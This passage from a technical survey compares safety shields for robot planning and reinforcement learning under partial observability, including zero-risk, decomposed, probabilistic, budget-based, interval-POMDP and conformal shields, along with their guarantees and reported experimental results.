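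A planner can use the shield in two ways. "Prior pruning" removes unsafe options for the robot's next move before the search begins. "On-the-fly backtracking" also checks every later action in the simulations. A planner that uses only prior pruning may assign a high value to a route even though the shield will block it two moves later.

To handle larger grids, Sheng and colleagues divide the map into rooms and compute a region for each. They start with the room that contains the goal and work outwards. In each new room, an exit counts as a goal if it leads to a winning support in a neighbouring room they have already done.

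The table shows the average total reward over 10 runs with these room-by-room shields. The figures in brackets are the average number of visits to unsafe states, which was zero for both shielded planners.

| Grid | States | No shield | Prior pruning | On-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (9 × 9) | 82 | 974 (1.9) | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel (9 × 9) | 470 | 742 (40.0) | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel (12 × 12) | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | −248 | 934 |
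| Rocks (8 × 8) | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks (9 × 9) | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | −119 | 540 |

On-the-fly checking matched or beat the unshielded planner on most of these grids, but on the largest it earned only about half as much. Computing a single shield for the whole map exceeded the one-hour limit on the last three grids. Shielded planning took about 0.2 to 1.4 seconds per step on the grids in the table, similar to planning without a shield.

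Dividing the map can make a shield stricter than necessary. In one example, a robot stands just inside a room, with obstacles two cells to the east and one cell to the south. Its only safe option is to step back into the previous room and move east again, repeating this until it happens to overshoot into a better cell. The calculation for each room could count this plan as safe only if the calculation for the other room already did, so neither does.

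The theorem is about the exact support, but the planner checks its particles, which may not include every possible state. If the planner draws 10,000 particles for its starting belief, a state with probability one in ten thousand is missing 37 percent of the time. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for prior pruning and say that a large enough set of particles makes that method safe. They describe on-the-fly checking as safe without this condition, but it relies on the same particles. Ten clean runs on one grid are too few to show that the planner is safe, because they rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. A designer could avoid the problem by tracking the exact support separately.

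### Combining small shields into a large one

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the problem in a similar way for learning agents. They split Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants. For Evade and Intercept, they use 16 parts, one for each combination of the robot's quadrant and the other agent's. Each part has its own sub-shield, which is given only the possible states in that part. The robot may take an action only if every sub-shield permits it.

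| Grid | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (10 × 10) | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle (20 × 20) | 401 | not finished | 1,605 s |
| Refuel (16 × 16) | 4,609 | not finished | 860 s |
| Evade (8 × 8) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept (16 × 16) | 49,235 | not finished | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. The state counts they list show about a fivefold increase, from 10,368 to 49,235. The largest Evade grid may be bigger, but its full model took too long to build. The gain is far greater when measured in belief supports, because their number can double with each extra state.

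Agents with sub-shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75 percent of training episodes, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield and 25 percent for agents without a shield. After training, agents with either kind of shielding reached the goal in 95 percent of episodes, and unshielded agents in 40 percent. The violation counts for the unshielded agents are identical to those from the earlier experiment with six grids, so they are not a second measurement.

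The proof for sub-shields shows that no permitted action leads to a bad state, but not that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the robot may be in either of two quadrants, and must go up in one and down in the other. No move is then permitted by both sub-shields. The robot can also get stuck after crossing a border, because each sub-shield treats the first cell beyond its quadrant as a safe place to stop unless that cell is bad. Sheng and colleagues avoid this second problem by checking that the next room has a safe continuation.

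### Replacing the support with a few numbers

When positions are continuous, even one room has infinitely many possible supports, so dividing the map doesn't help. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a few numbers that summarize what the robot needs to remember. Like the zero-risk shield, their method ignores probabilities and requires safety whatever the environment does.

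In their example, a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It can change its height by at most 1 per step. A beacon reports the robot's height once, but the reading is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never learns which. The robot stores the reading as w and adds each later change in height to it, so its true height is always either w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to 1.5, its height is either 0.5 or 2.5, and it gets through a door in both cases.

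A rougher summary would record only that the height is between w − 1 and w + 1, which is true but useless because that range also includes the wall between the doors. The method of Pan and colleagues uses short safe runs to learn which summary to keep, then works out which values of it are winning. For 29 of 30 problems with continuous states and actions, their tool, Verena, either produced a safe strategy or proved that none exists, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. Verena returns a strategy rather than a shield, but its set of winning memory values serves the same purpose as a winning region.

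### Several agents that cannot communicate

When several robots share a grid, whether a move is safe can depend on what another robot does at the same moment. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and they are safe if at most one goes through. If they can't communicate, a shield can't allow both robots to either go or wait, because both might go. It has to block one robot, chosen in advance, from going.

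In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) automate this choice. The designer describes which combinations of robot positions are safe at each stage. Software turns this description into a shield for the whole group, then into a separate shield for each robot. Each local shield tracks every situation consistent with what its robot has seen. Any combination of actions that the local shields permit is safe.

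Their first example has two robots that see nothing. Their observations never change, so no fixed rule from observations to actions can help them. The designer instead specifies a three-step sequence of positions that takes both robots to their targets. The local shields count the steps, and the model checker PRISM confirms that the probability of a collision is zero.

Yang and Yoshida then tested robots that choose at random among their permitted moves. The cautious shield applies one rule to every situation, while the flexible one has a separate rule for each combination of observations. The results below are for four-by-four grids with nine obstacles.

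| Robots and view | Shield | Collision | No safe action available | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| 2, see two cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2, see two cells | flexible | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2, see nothing | flexible | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | none | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 3, see one cell | flexible | 0% | 41% | 26% |
| 3, see two cells | flexible | 0% | 2% | 53% |

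The cautious shield prevents collisions largely by making robots stay where they are. The flexible one does much better when robots can see each other coming, but when they can't, it often has no action left that it can guarantee is safe. A real robot would still have to do something at that point, so the zero in the collision column is then weak evidence of how it would fare.

### When the danger is one in ten thousand

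The main objection to zero-risk shields is that they block an action if it would be unsafe in any state the agent might be in, even one with a probability of one in ten thousand. In the two-cell example, the shield still forbids a step to the right after ten silent readings in a row, even though the robot is almost certainly in the safe cell. Scarbro and Mangal argue that this makes the shield too conservative for some realistic problems, and in their 2026 test it blocked nearly every run.

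One argument for blocking every action that could lead to a bad state is that any other definition of safety requires probabilities. A shield that allows a risk of one in ten thousand but blocks a risk of one half needs estimates that distinguish the two. Estimating the probability of rare events takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that something happens less than once in ten thousand trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in which it doesn't happen at all.

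A designer can make the shield less restrictive by leaving very unlikely transitions off the list, but safety then depends on probabilities again, because the guarantee holds only until one of the omitted transitions occurs. A transition with a one in ten thousand chance of occurring at each step has about a 0.5 percent chance of occurring at least once in 50 steps, and about a 63 percent chance in 10,000 steps.

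How much the strictness limits the robot depends on what else the robot can do. On Evade it barely hurt performance, because another move was usually as good as the blocked one. On Refuel it kept the robot from reaching its goal when time was short. The sensors matter even more. In the standard grids, each state gives a single observation, so one reading can rule out many states. A camera with a neural network may give any label in any state, even if only rarely, so no reading ever removes a state from the support. The shield then has to keep the robot safe in every position its moves could have taken it to.

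## Blocking actions when some risk is allowed

A zero-risk shield can check each action separately, because a policy is perfectly safe only if every possible run is safe. A limit such as "at most 10 percent risk" is harder to enforce one action at a time, because it applies to all possible runs taken together and the shield has information only about the run in progress.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once. A shield could allow B at the second step because the agent can still choose A from then on. But a shield that applies this rule at every step allows B four times, for a total risk of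 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. To enforce the limit, the shield must record the risks the agent has already taken.

This agent sees its exact state, as do the agents in most research on shields that allow some risk.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

The usual probabilistic shield comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Write Vmin(s) for the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s under any policy. The best achievable risk after taking action a is then

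risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vmin(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The shield allows action a in state s if δ · risk(s, a) ≤ Vmin(s), where Vmin(s) is the risk of the safest action in s and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Setting δ to 1 allows only the safest actions, and setting it to 0 allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has an action it can take. Jansen and colleagues compute the risks on only the part of the model that matters for safety. In their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, this part is at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

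The test uses a ratio, so it is very strict wherever a perfectly safe action exists. Vmin(s) is then zero, and for any δ above zero the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a million. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) compares probabilities of staying safe instead. Its shield, tested on slippery gridworlds, blocks an action if the action's best chance of staying safe over the next h steps is less than λ times the best chance available from any action. With λ = 0.95, an agent with a perfectly safe alternative may still take a risk of 0.05. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also defines the test on the probability of staying safe.

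Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield with no time limit would be almost as strict as a zero-risk one, because small risks at every step add up to certain failure. They suggest setting the time limit h to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

Some shields use a fixed limit instead of a comparison. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield allows an action if the agent can then keep its risk over the next h steps below a threshold. The shield does not count risks the agent took earlier, so the agent can reach a state where no action meets this condition. The shield then allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

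### Two acceptable steps that break the limit

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues give a small example of how a relative comparison fails. One can picture this as a robot passing two ledges and then a gate. At each ledge, it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that is fatal with probability 0.1. The gate is fatal with probability 0.1 whatever the robot does. The total risk must be at most 0.2.

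| Short cuts taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Both | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

At either ledge, the detour leaves a risk of 0.1 and the shortcut leaves 0.19, assuming the robot is careful afterwards. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts, since 0.5 × 0.19 is below 0.1, and the robot exceeds the risk limit. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No value of δ allows exactly one shortcut, because the comparison is the same at both ledges.

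The relative test can also fail on a single decision. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1 and the shield uses δ = 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has 0.15, the shield allows the second action, which breaks the limit. If one action has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.1, the shield blocks the second action even though no policy can break the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that both failures are possible for every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

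### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

At the second ledge, remembering what the robot did at the first is enough, but in general even a complete record of the run is not. Ideally, a shield would be safe, meaning that any agent using it stays within the limit, and fully permissive, meaning that it never changes the behaviour of an agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway. Zero-risk shields for fully observable models have both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small model in which no shield has both.

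In an example with a risk limit of 0.5, the robot enters a left or a right room with probability ½ each. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one. Choosing the fatal action in just one room gives a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but choosing it in both gives a risk of 1.

Suppose a shield were both safe and fully permissive, and consider a robot that would choose the fatal action in either room. When this robot is in the left room, the shield either interferes or doesn't.

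1. If it interferes, it must also interfere with a robot that would choose the fatal action on the left but the safe one on the right. The two robots have identical histories at this point and are trying to do the same thing. But the second robot's total risk is 0.5, so the shield has changed an acceptable policy.
2. If it doesn't interfere on the left, it must interfere on the right to keep the total risk within 0.5. It then also interferes with a robot that would choose the safe action on the left and the fatal one on the right, which is acceptable too.

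The construction also works for other limits. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the robot can enter the two-room model with probability 0.2 and otherwise be safe.

A limit of zero avoids the problem because a fatal action in one room is then unacceptable whatever the robot would do in the other. The proof also relies on the shield having access only to the history and the agent's current choice. A program given the agent's complete policy can compute the policy's total risk in advance and leave the policy unchanged if that risk meets the limit.

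### Shields with one guarantee or the other

Since no shield can have both properties in every model, Heck and colleagues define several shields that each keep one of them. When any of these shields blocks a choice, it substitutes one of the safest actions.

The optimistic shield adds up how much extra risk the agent has taken on the current path:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (risk(sₖ, aₖ) − Vmin(sₖ))

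Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the agent's choices. The shield allows a choice as long as this sum is at most the limit minus Vmin of the starting state. For the two ledges, this difference is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield correctly blocks it.

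The same calculation goes wrong in the two-room model. The fatal action has an incurred risk of ½ × 1 = 0.5 in each room, which is allowed, so the robot can choose it in both rooms and be certain to fail. The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it ensures only that the choices on each path, taken separately, could belong to some acceptable policy.

The pessimistic shield allows a risky choice only if the total risk would stay within the limit even with the agent acting as dangerously as possible everywhere else. At the first ledge, the worst-case total risk is 0.271, so the shield blocks the short cut. The detour lowers this risk to 0.19, and the shield then allows the short cut at the second ledge. In the two-room model, it blocks both fatal actions. This shield is always safe, but it may interfere with acceptable policies.

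A saturated shield is safe and could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The two-room model has many.

| Shield | Fatal action on the left | Fatal action on the right | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated, first example | Allowed | Blocked | 0.5 |
| Saturated, second example | Blocked | Allowed | 0.5 |
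| Saturated, third example | Allowed with probability up to 0.3 | Allowed with probability up to 0.7 | 0.5 |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, so they approach it step by step. To build their offline shield, they start by allowing only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past behaviour. For each recorded history and choice, a program computes the highest risk of any policy the shield would allow if it also allowed that choice after that history. If this risk is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful choice would have needed later.

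The online shield builds its log while the agent runs. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it and may allow it from the next episode on. The shield has to wait because, if it updated itself during an episode, it could permit the fatal action both to a robot in the left room and to a robot in the right room. Each update would look acceptable by itself, but the total risk would be 1.

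The limit applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 0.05, a thousand training episodes could include about 50 failures. Könighofer and colleagues also note that the usual convergence guarantees for learning algorithms hold for a shielded agent only if the shield stays fixed, and an online shield changes.

### Making the agent divide its risk in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get a safe shield by changing what the agent has to choose. The agent's state includes a risk budget q, which starts at the limit p. With each action a, the agent also assigns a budget q′(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield enforces two conditions:

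- Σ T(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new budgets is no higher than the old one
- q′(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β(s′) is an upper bound on Vmin(s′).

The second condition ensures that the agent can always stay within its new budget. It also forces the agent to assign a budget of 1 to every bad state, so every failed run has a budget of 1. Since the average budget over all runs never rises above p, at most a fraction p of the runs can fail.

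In the two-room model, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each. A budget of 1 allows the fatal action. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the assignment gives the shield information about what the agent may do in the room it doesn't enter. The drawback is that an existing agent must learn to assign budgets before it can use the shield.

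Ho and colleagues' budget for constrained POMDPs, described earlier, also changes from step to step, but the amount left after each step is the same whatever the agent observes. Here the agent can instead save risk for the outcomes where it is most useful. *ProSh* (2025) extends budgets of this kind to agents that learn without a model, though they still need to see the state.

### How often the shields interfere

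Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a 15-cell corridor with a pit, two drone delivery grids with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, and a power management problem. The three agents were a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and each offline shield used a log of one million steps. Every model had at least one policy with no risk.

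Each entry below gives the agent's risk with the shield, then the share of its choices that the shield allowed, both in percent. The "additive" shield uses a version of the relative test that compares two risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

| Task and agent | Risk without shield | Limit | Zero-risk | Additive | Optimistic | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 48 | 20 | 0 / 77 | 48 / 100 | 17 / 100 | 10 / 91 | 6 / 87 |
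| Small drone grid, greedy | 24 | 5 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 21 | 23 / 81 | 5 / 26 | 5 / 25 |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 24 | 20 | 0 / 21 | 24 / 100 | 24 / 100 | 20 / 66 | 16 / 54 |
| Small drone grid, timid | 1 | 20 | 0 / 55 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 86 | 1 / 81 |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 91 | 20 | 0 / 16 | 14 / 92 | 59 / 97 | 20 / 74 | 20 / 73 |
| Large drone grid, random | almost 100 | 5 | 0 / 76 | 10 / 76 | 78 / 100 | 5 / 77 | 4 / 76 |

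The additive shield often behaved either like a zero-risk shield or like no shield at all. On the small drone grid, it switched from the first behavior to the second when the limit rose from 5 to 20 percent. The original ratio test behaved exactly like a zero-risk shield for every δ, as expected when the lowest risk is zero. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same share of choices as the zero-risk shield in every test.

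The optimistic shield did worst with the random agent because it multiplies each risk by the probability of the history so far before adding up the risks. If an agent picks one of four moves at random, any particular sequence of ten moves has a probability of at most about one in a million, so later risks add almost nothing to the sum.

The offline and online shields stayed within the risk limit and usually allowed more than the zero-risk shield, but they also blocked actions by agents that would have stayed within the limit anyway. Without a shield, the timid agent on the small drone grid has a risk of about 1 percent, far below the limit of 20 percent, yet the offline shield blocked 14 percent of its choices. A shield built from a complete record of this agent would allow everything it does, so the blocked choices must come from histories missing from the log. Random agents produce many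 such histories, which probably explains why logging helped them so little on the drone grids.

A shield that ignores history can learn from fewer records, because one entry covers every visit to a state. In power management, at a limit of 20 percent, Heck and colleagues' memoryless version allowed all of the random agent's choices, compared with 84 percent for the offline shield. On the large drone grid, it allowed only 16 percent of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 74 percent for the offline shield. The online shield handled at least 700 choices per second in the main tests, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

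### What carries over when the state is hidden

The impossibility theorem also applies to POMDPs, since MDPs are a special case, but not every POMDP has the problem. If the two rooms looked alike and the same action was fatal in both, a robot that chose deterministically would act the same way in each, so its action in one room would reveal its whole policy to the shield.

The constructions are harder to transfer to POMDPs, where the belief takes the place of the state. A shield then needs the lowest achievable risk from each belief, and the robot may reach infinitely many beliefs. As explained earlier, a program can approximate this risk but cannot always decide whether it is below a given number.

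Fortunately, the safety proofs do not need the exact minimum. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only an upper bound that is "inductive", which means that in every state some action keeps the average bound at the next step from rising. The equivalent for beliefs is a function U that equals 1 once the robot is known to have failed and satisfies the following condition at every other belief b, for some action a:

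Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) · U(b′) ≤ U(b), where b′ is the belief after observation z.

A fallback controller provides such a function. Take any finite-state controller and its failure probabilities x(s, n) for each state s and memory node n, which the product chain gives exactly. Then set

U(b) = minₙ Σₛ b(s) · x(s, n).

This is the controller's risk if it takes over at belief b in its best memory node. The condition holds because the average risk doesn't change while the robot follows the controller, and switching to a better node can only lower it. The budget argument then works for beliefs as it does for states. Any controller from PAYNT or CPLUS could serve as the fallback, as long as its risk from the starting belief is within the limit.

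In the two-cell example, the fallback is to stand still, so U is zero until the robot falls. If the limit is 0.02, then before the reading the robot can reserve a budget of 0.024 for silence and 0 for a beep. The average is 0.74 × 0.024 = 0.018, which is below the limit. The robot may then step after silence, which a zero-risk shield would forbid.

The other shields also work with bounds, as long as each bound errs in the right direction.

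| Shield | What can replace the exact risk of a belief | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The lowest risk if the robot could see its state | Never interferes with an acceptable policy |
| Pessimistic | The highest risk if the robot could see its state, plus a fallback controller | Total risk stays within the limit |
| Offline and online | The fallback controller's risk wherever the log ends | Total risk stays within the limit |
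| Budgets | The fallback controller's risk | Total risk stays within the limit |

A poor fallback controller makes the last two rows stricter than necessary but not unsafe. If the controller's risk exceeds the limit at the start, the designer has to find a better controller before using the shield. The calculations assume that the robot knows its sensors' error rates and can compute its belief exactly.

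### Recent attempts for POMDPs

Most work on POMDPs from 2025 and 2026 does not control the total risk of an arbitrary agent. The shields that Carr and colleagues combined in 2025 still allow no risk. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a compact summary of the history, instead of computing a belief, to estimate the probability that each action will soon cause a violation. But limiting the near-term risk of each action does not limit the total risk, as the four-step example shows.

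*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) makes a planner more cautious about its current state. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Suppose a robot is in a dangerous cell with probability 0.027, and being there costs 1. The ordinary expected cost is 0.027, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is 0.27. The planner adds up the CVaR costs from each step. An existing planner can use the method with a change only to its cost calculation. The guarantees concern how accurately the planner estimates the total cost, so they do not limit the probability of failure.

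The method of Vahs and colleagues, described earlier, aims to limit risk over a whole mission rather than at each moment separately. The difference can be large if a robot can leave the unsafe area after entering it. For example, a robot could have a 0.05 probability of being inside at each of 20 moments and still be certain to enter at some point. The shield of Scarbro and Mangal also has a guarantee that covers several steps.

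## Sensors whose error rates are measured, and tests on hardware

A shield that allows some risk acts on a belief, and that belief is correct only if the sensor's assumed error rates are correct, so somebody has to measure those rates.

In the two-cell example, a robot that steps to the right when the sensor is silent will fall if it starts in B, the sensor fails to beep and the move succeeds. If m is the probability that the sensor stays silent in B, the total risk is 0.2 × m × 0.9 = 0.18m. With m = 0.1, the risk is 0.018, which is within a limit of 0.02. If m is really 0.2, the risk is 0.036, but a robot that assumes m = 0.1 still calculates 0.018.

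Suppose the designer tests the sensor 100 times in B and it misses 10 times. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for m is then 0.049 to 0.176, so the risk could be as high as 0.032. After 1,000 tests with 100 misses, the risk could still be as high as 0.022. The upper bound on the risk drops below the limit, to 0.019, only with something like 10,000 tests and 1,000 misses.

### From one belief to a set of beliefs

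Scarbro and Mangal build such intervals into an interval POMDP, which has exact transition probabilities but a lower and an upper bound on each observation probability O(z | s). To get the bounds, they count how often a perception network outputs each label for each true state and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from the counts.

The model is correct only if every interval contains its true rate. This happens with probability at least λ if the intervals' error probabilities add up to 1 − λ. TaxiNet, a task in which an aircraft follows the centreline of a runway, has 16 states and 16 labels, and therefore 256 intervals. For λ = 0.95, each interval may be wrong with probability only about 0.0002, which makes it nearly twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

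With intervals, a history no longer determines one belief. In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example there are two states, the state never changes, and the belief in state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot then receives a reading o. In state 1, the raw interval for o is 0.65 to 0.95, but the only other reading has a probability between 0.10 and 0.30, so o must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the lowest new belief in state 1 when the old belief is lowest, o is least likely in state 1 and o is most likely in state 2:

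0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest:

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the interval shield allows it only if it is safe with probability at least 0.6. The shield blocks the action because the lowest belief in state 1 is 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a single belief of 0.73 and allow the action. If the robot waits and receives o again, the lowest belief rises to 0.67, and the interval shield allows the action too.

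With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable, because each combination of interval endpoints can produce a new extreme belief and the number of combinations multiplies at every step. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. These bounds define a box around the exact set, which is updated by linear programming. Any extra beliefs in the box make the shield stricter but not less safe.

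Their method also lets the error rates change from step to step within the intervals. Suppose the robot in the example receives o and then the other reading. If the rates can change between the two readings, state 1 can give o with probability 0.7 and then the other reading with probability 0.1, and the robot's belief in state 1 can be as low as 0.127. If the rates are fixed, the two probabilities must add up to one, and the lowest belief is 0.2.

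On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared the box with beliefs sampled from the exact set. On average, an action's lowest score in the box was 0.063 below its lowest score among samples with fixed rates, and 0.048 below its lowest among samples with changing rates. Most of the extra strictness therefore seems to come from the box. But sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so these figures may overstate the box's contribution.

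### A guarantee that shrinks at every step

The interval shield starts from a simpler shield for a robot that sees its exact state. For each state in a safe set, the simpler shield lists permitted actions, each of which keeps the robot in the set with probability at least γ. For a robot with imperfect sensors, Scarbro and Mangal add up the probabilities that a belief assigns to the states whose lists contain the proposed action. The interval shield allows the action only if this sum is at least β for every belief in the box.

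One step then keeps the robot safe with probability at least βγ. Over H steps, the theorem states that, with probability at least λ over the data,

Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ.

If a designer repeated the whole measurement many times, at least a fraction λ of the repetitions would yield intervals that contain the true rates. For those intervals, (βγ)ᴴ limits how often the robot leaves the safe set.

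With γ = 1, which holds in all of Scarbro and Mangal's tests, the guaranteed probability is as follows.

| β | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The highest threshold they tested was 0.95, so none of their experiments comes with a guarantee that an operator would find reassuring.

The guarantee covers sampling error, but not a change in conditions. If the designer collects images on clear days and the aircraft taxis in fog, the true error rates may lie far outside the intervals. The model also assumes that, in a given state, a misreading at one step doesn't make another more likely at the next. A network that misreads a runway marking will probably misread it again a moment later, so ten identical labels in a row can be much weaker evidence than the belief update assumes. Letting the rates vary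 within their intervals doesn't solve this, because after one misreading the chance of another may be well above the upper bound.

### Results on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on TaxiNet, on adapted versions of Obstacle and Refuel, and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. A neural network trained without a shield proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, the agent took a random permitted action. A run could fail, get stuck because the shield permitted no action, or end safely after 15 to 30 steps. They ran each condition 200 times.

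The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and ended safely, in that order. For each shield with a threshold, it shows the results for the value of β that had the fewest failures.

| Task | Interval shield | Single belief | Latest reading only | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (16 states) | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle (50 states) | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
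| CartPole (82 states) | infeasible | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel (344 states) | infeasible | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | infeasible |

On Obstacle, runs failed about a third as often with the interval shield as with the single-belief shield, mainly because more of them got stuck. Among the runs that did not get stuck, 28 percent failed with the interval shield and 34 percent with the single-belief shield. Obstacle gives the robot only three different observations for 50 states, so a shield that requires near certainty usually permits no action.

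On TaxiNet the advantage is less certain. The interval shield failed in 25.5 percent of runs at β = 0.90 but in 34 percent at the stricter β = 0.95, which suggests that picking the best of nine thresholds overstates the result. In a separate test with intervals of different widths and error rates chosen to be harmful, the interval shield's lowest failure rate was 27 percent, with 19.5 percent of runs stuck, while the single-belief shield's lowest was 29.5 percent, with almost no runs stuck.

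The support-based shield, which tracks only which states are possible, had no winning region on TaxiNet. Almost any label there can occur in several states that need different steering corrections. A shield with no winning region permits no action, so the 9 percent of failures presumably happened before it first acted. On CartPole, a single reading nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that Scarbro and Mangal could compute did about equally well.

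In Refuel, a strict threshold can keep the agent from finishing its task. A trained agent solved the original version almost perfectly, so Scarbro and Mangal changed the sensors to hide whether the rover had crashed and whether its tank was empty. The interval shield's linear programs then took too long, and the support-based shield had too many reachable supports to handle. The single-belief shield had no failures but left 84 percent of runs stuck. With the threshold β lowered to 0.5, a shield that used only the latest reading completed 97 percent of runs and failed in 3 percent.

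The interval shield was too slow to scale. On TaxiNet it needed 83 milliseconds per step, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief. A faster variant that tracks 500 sampled beliefs needed 21 milliseconds and ran on all four tasks, but it has no guarantee, because the samples can miss the worst belief. On Refuel, this variant avoided failures only by getting stuck in every run.

The measured safety was well above the guarantee. At β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees that at least 36 percent of TaxiNet runs and 28 percent of Obstacle runs avoid failure, and the observed figures were 66 and 94 percent. A gap is expected because the proof assumes the worst belief at every step and that every unlisted action causes failure.

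These trials can't show whether the intervals contain the true error rates, because the true rates were chosen from inside them. In the "uniform" condition of the table, each run drew its error rates at random from the intervals. In an "adversarial" condition, a search chose fixed rates within the intervals to cause many failures, and the gap on Obstacle narrowed to 7.5 versus 12 percent. The intervals for Obstacle and Refuel came from a hand-written sensor model with added noise rather than from measurements, while those for TaxiNet came from the recorded errors of a taxiing network.

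### Predicting a set of states from each image

Another way to handle a fallible camera is to have the network output a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to choose each set so that it contains the true state with a stated probability, such as 0.95. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The shield doesn't need a belief or a model of the camera.

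The stated probability is an average over the images used for calibration. Suppose 90 percent of them show the aircraft near the centreline, where the sets are always right, and 10 percent show it near the edge, where the sets are right half the time. The average is 0.95, but the probability is only 0.5 for an aircraft that has drifted to the edge. Measuring error rates separately for each state, as in the interval POMDP, avoids this problem.

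Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on failures over many steps only for agents that see their state perfectly and never get stuck. They leave imperfect perception to future work, because a shield changes where the agent goes and therefore the mix of images it sees. In tests with a simulated Turtlebot and 5,500 camera images, higher confidence led to larger sets, fewer failures and more runs in which the robot got stuck.

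Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs, using the error data from the simulated robot. The results below are for randomly drawn error rates over 20 steps.

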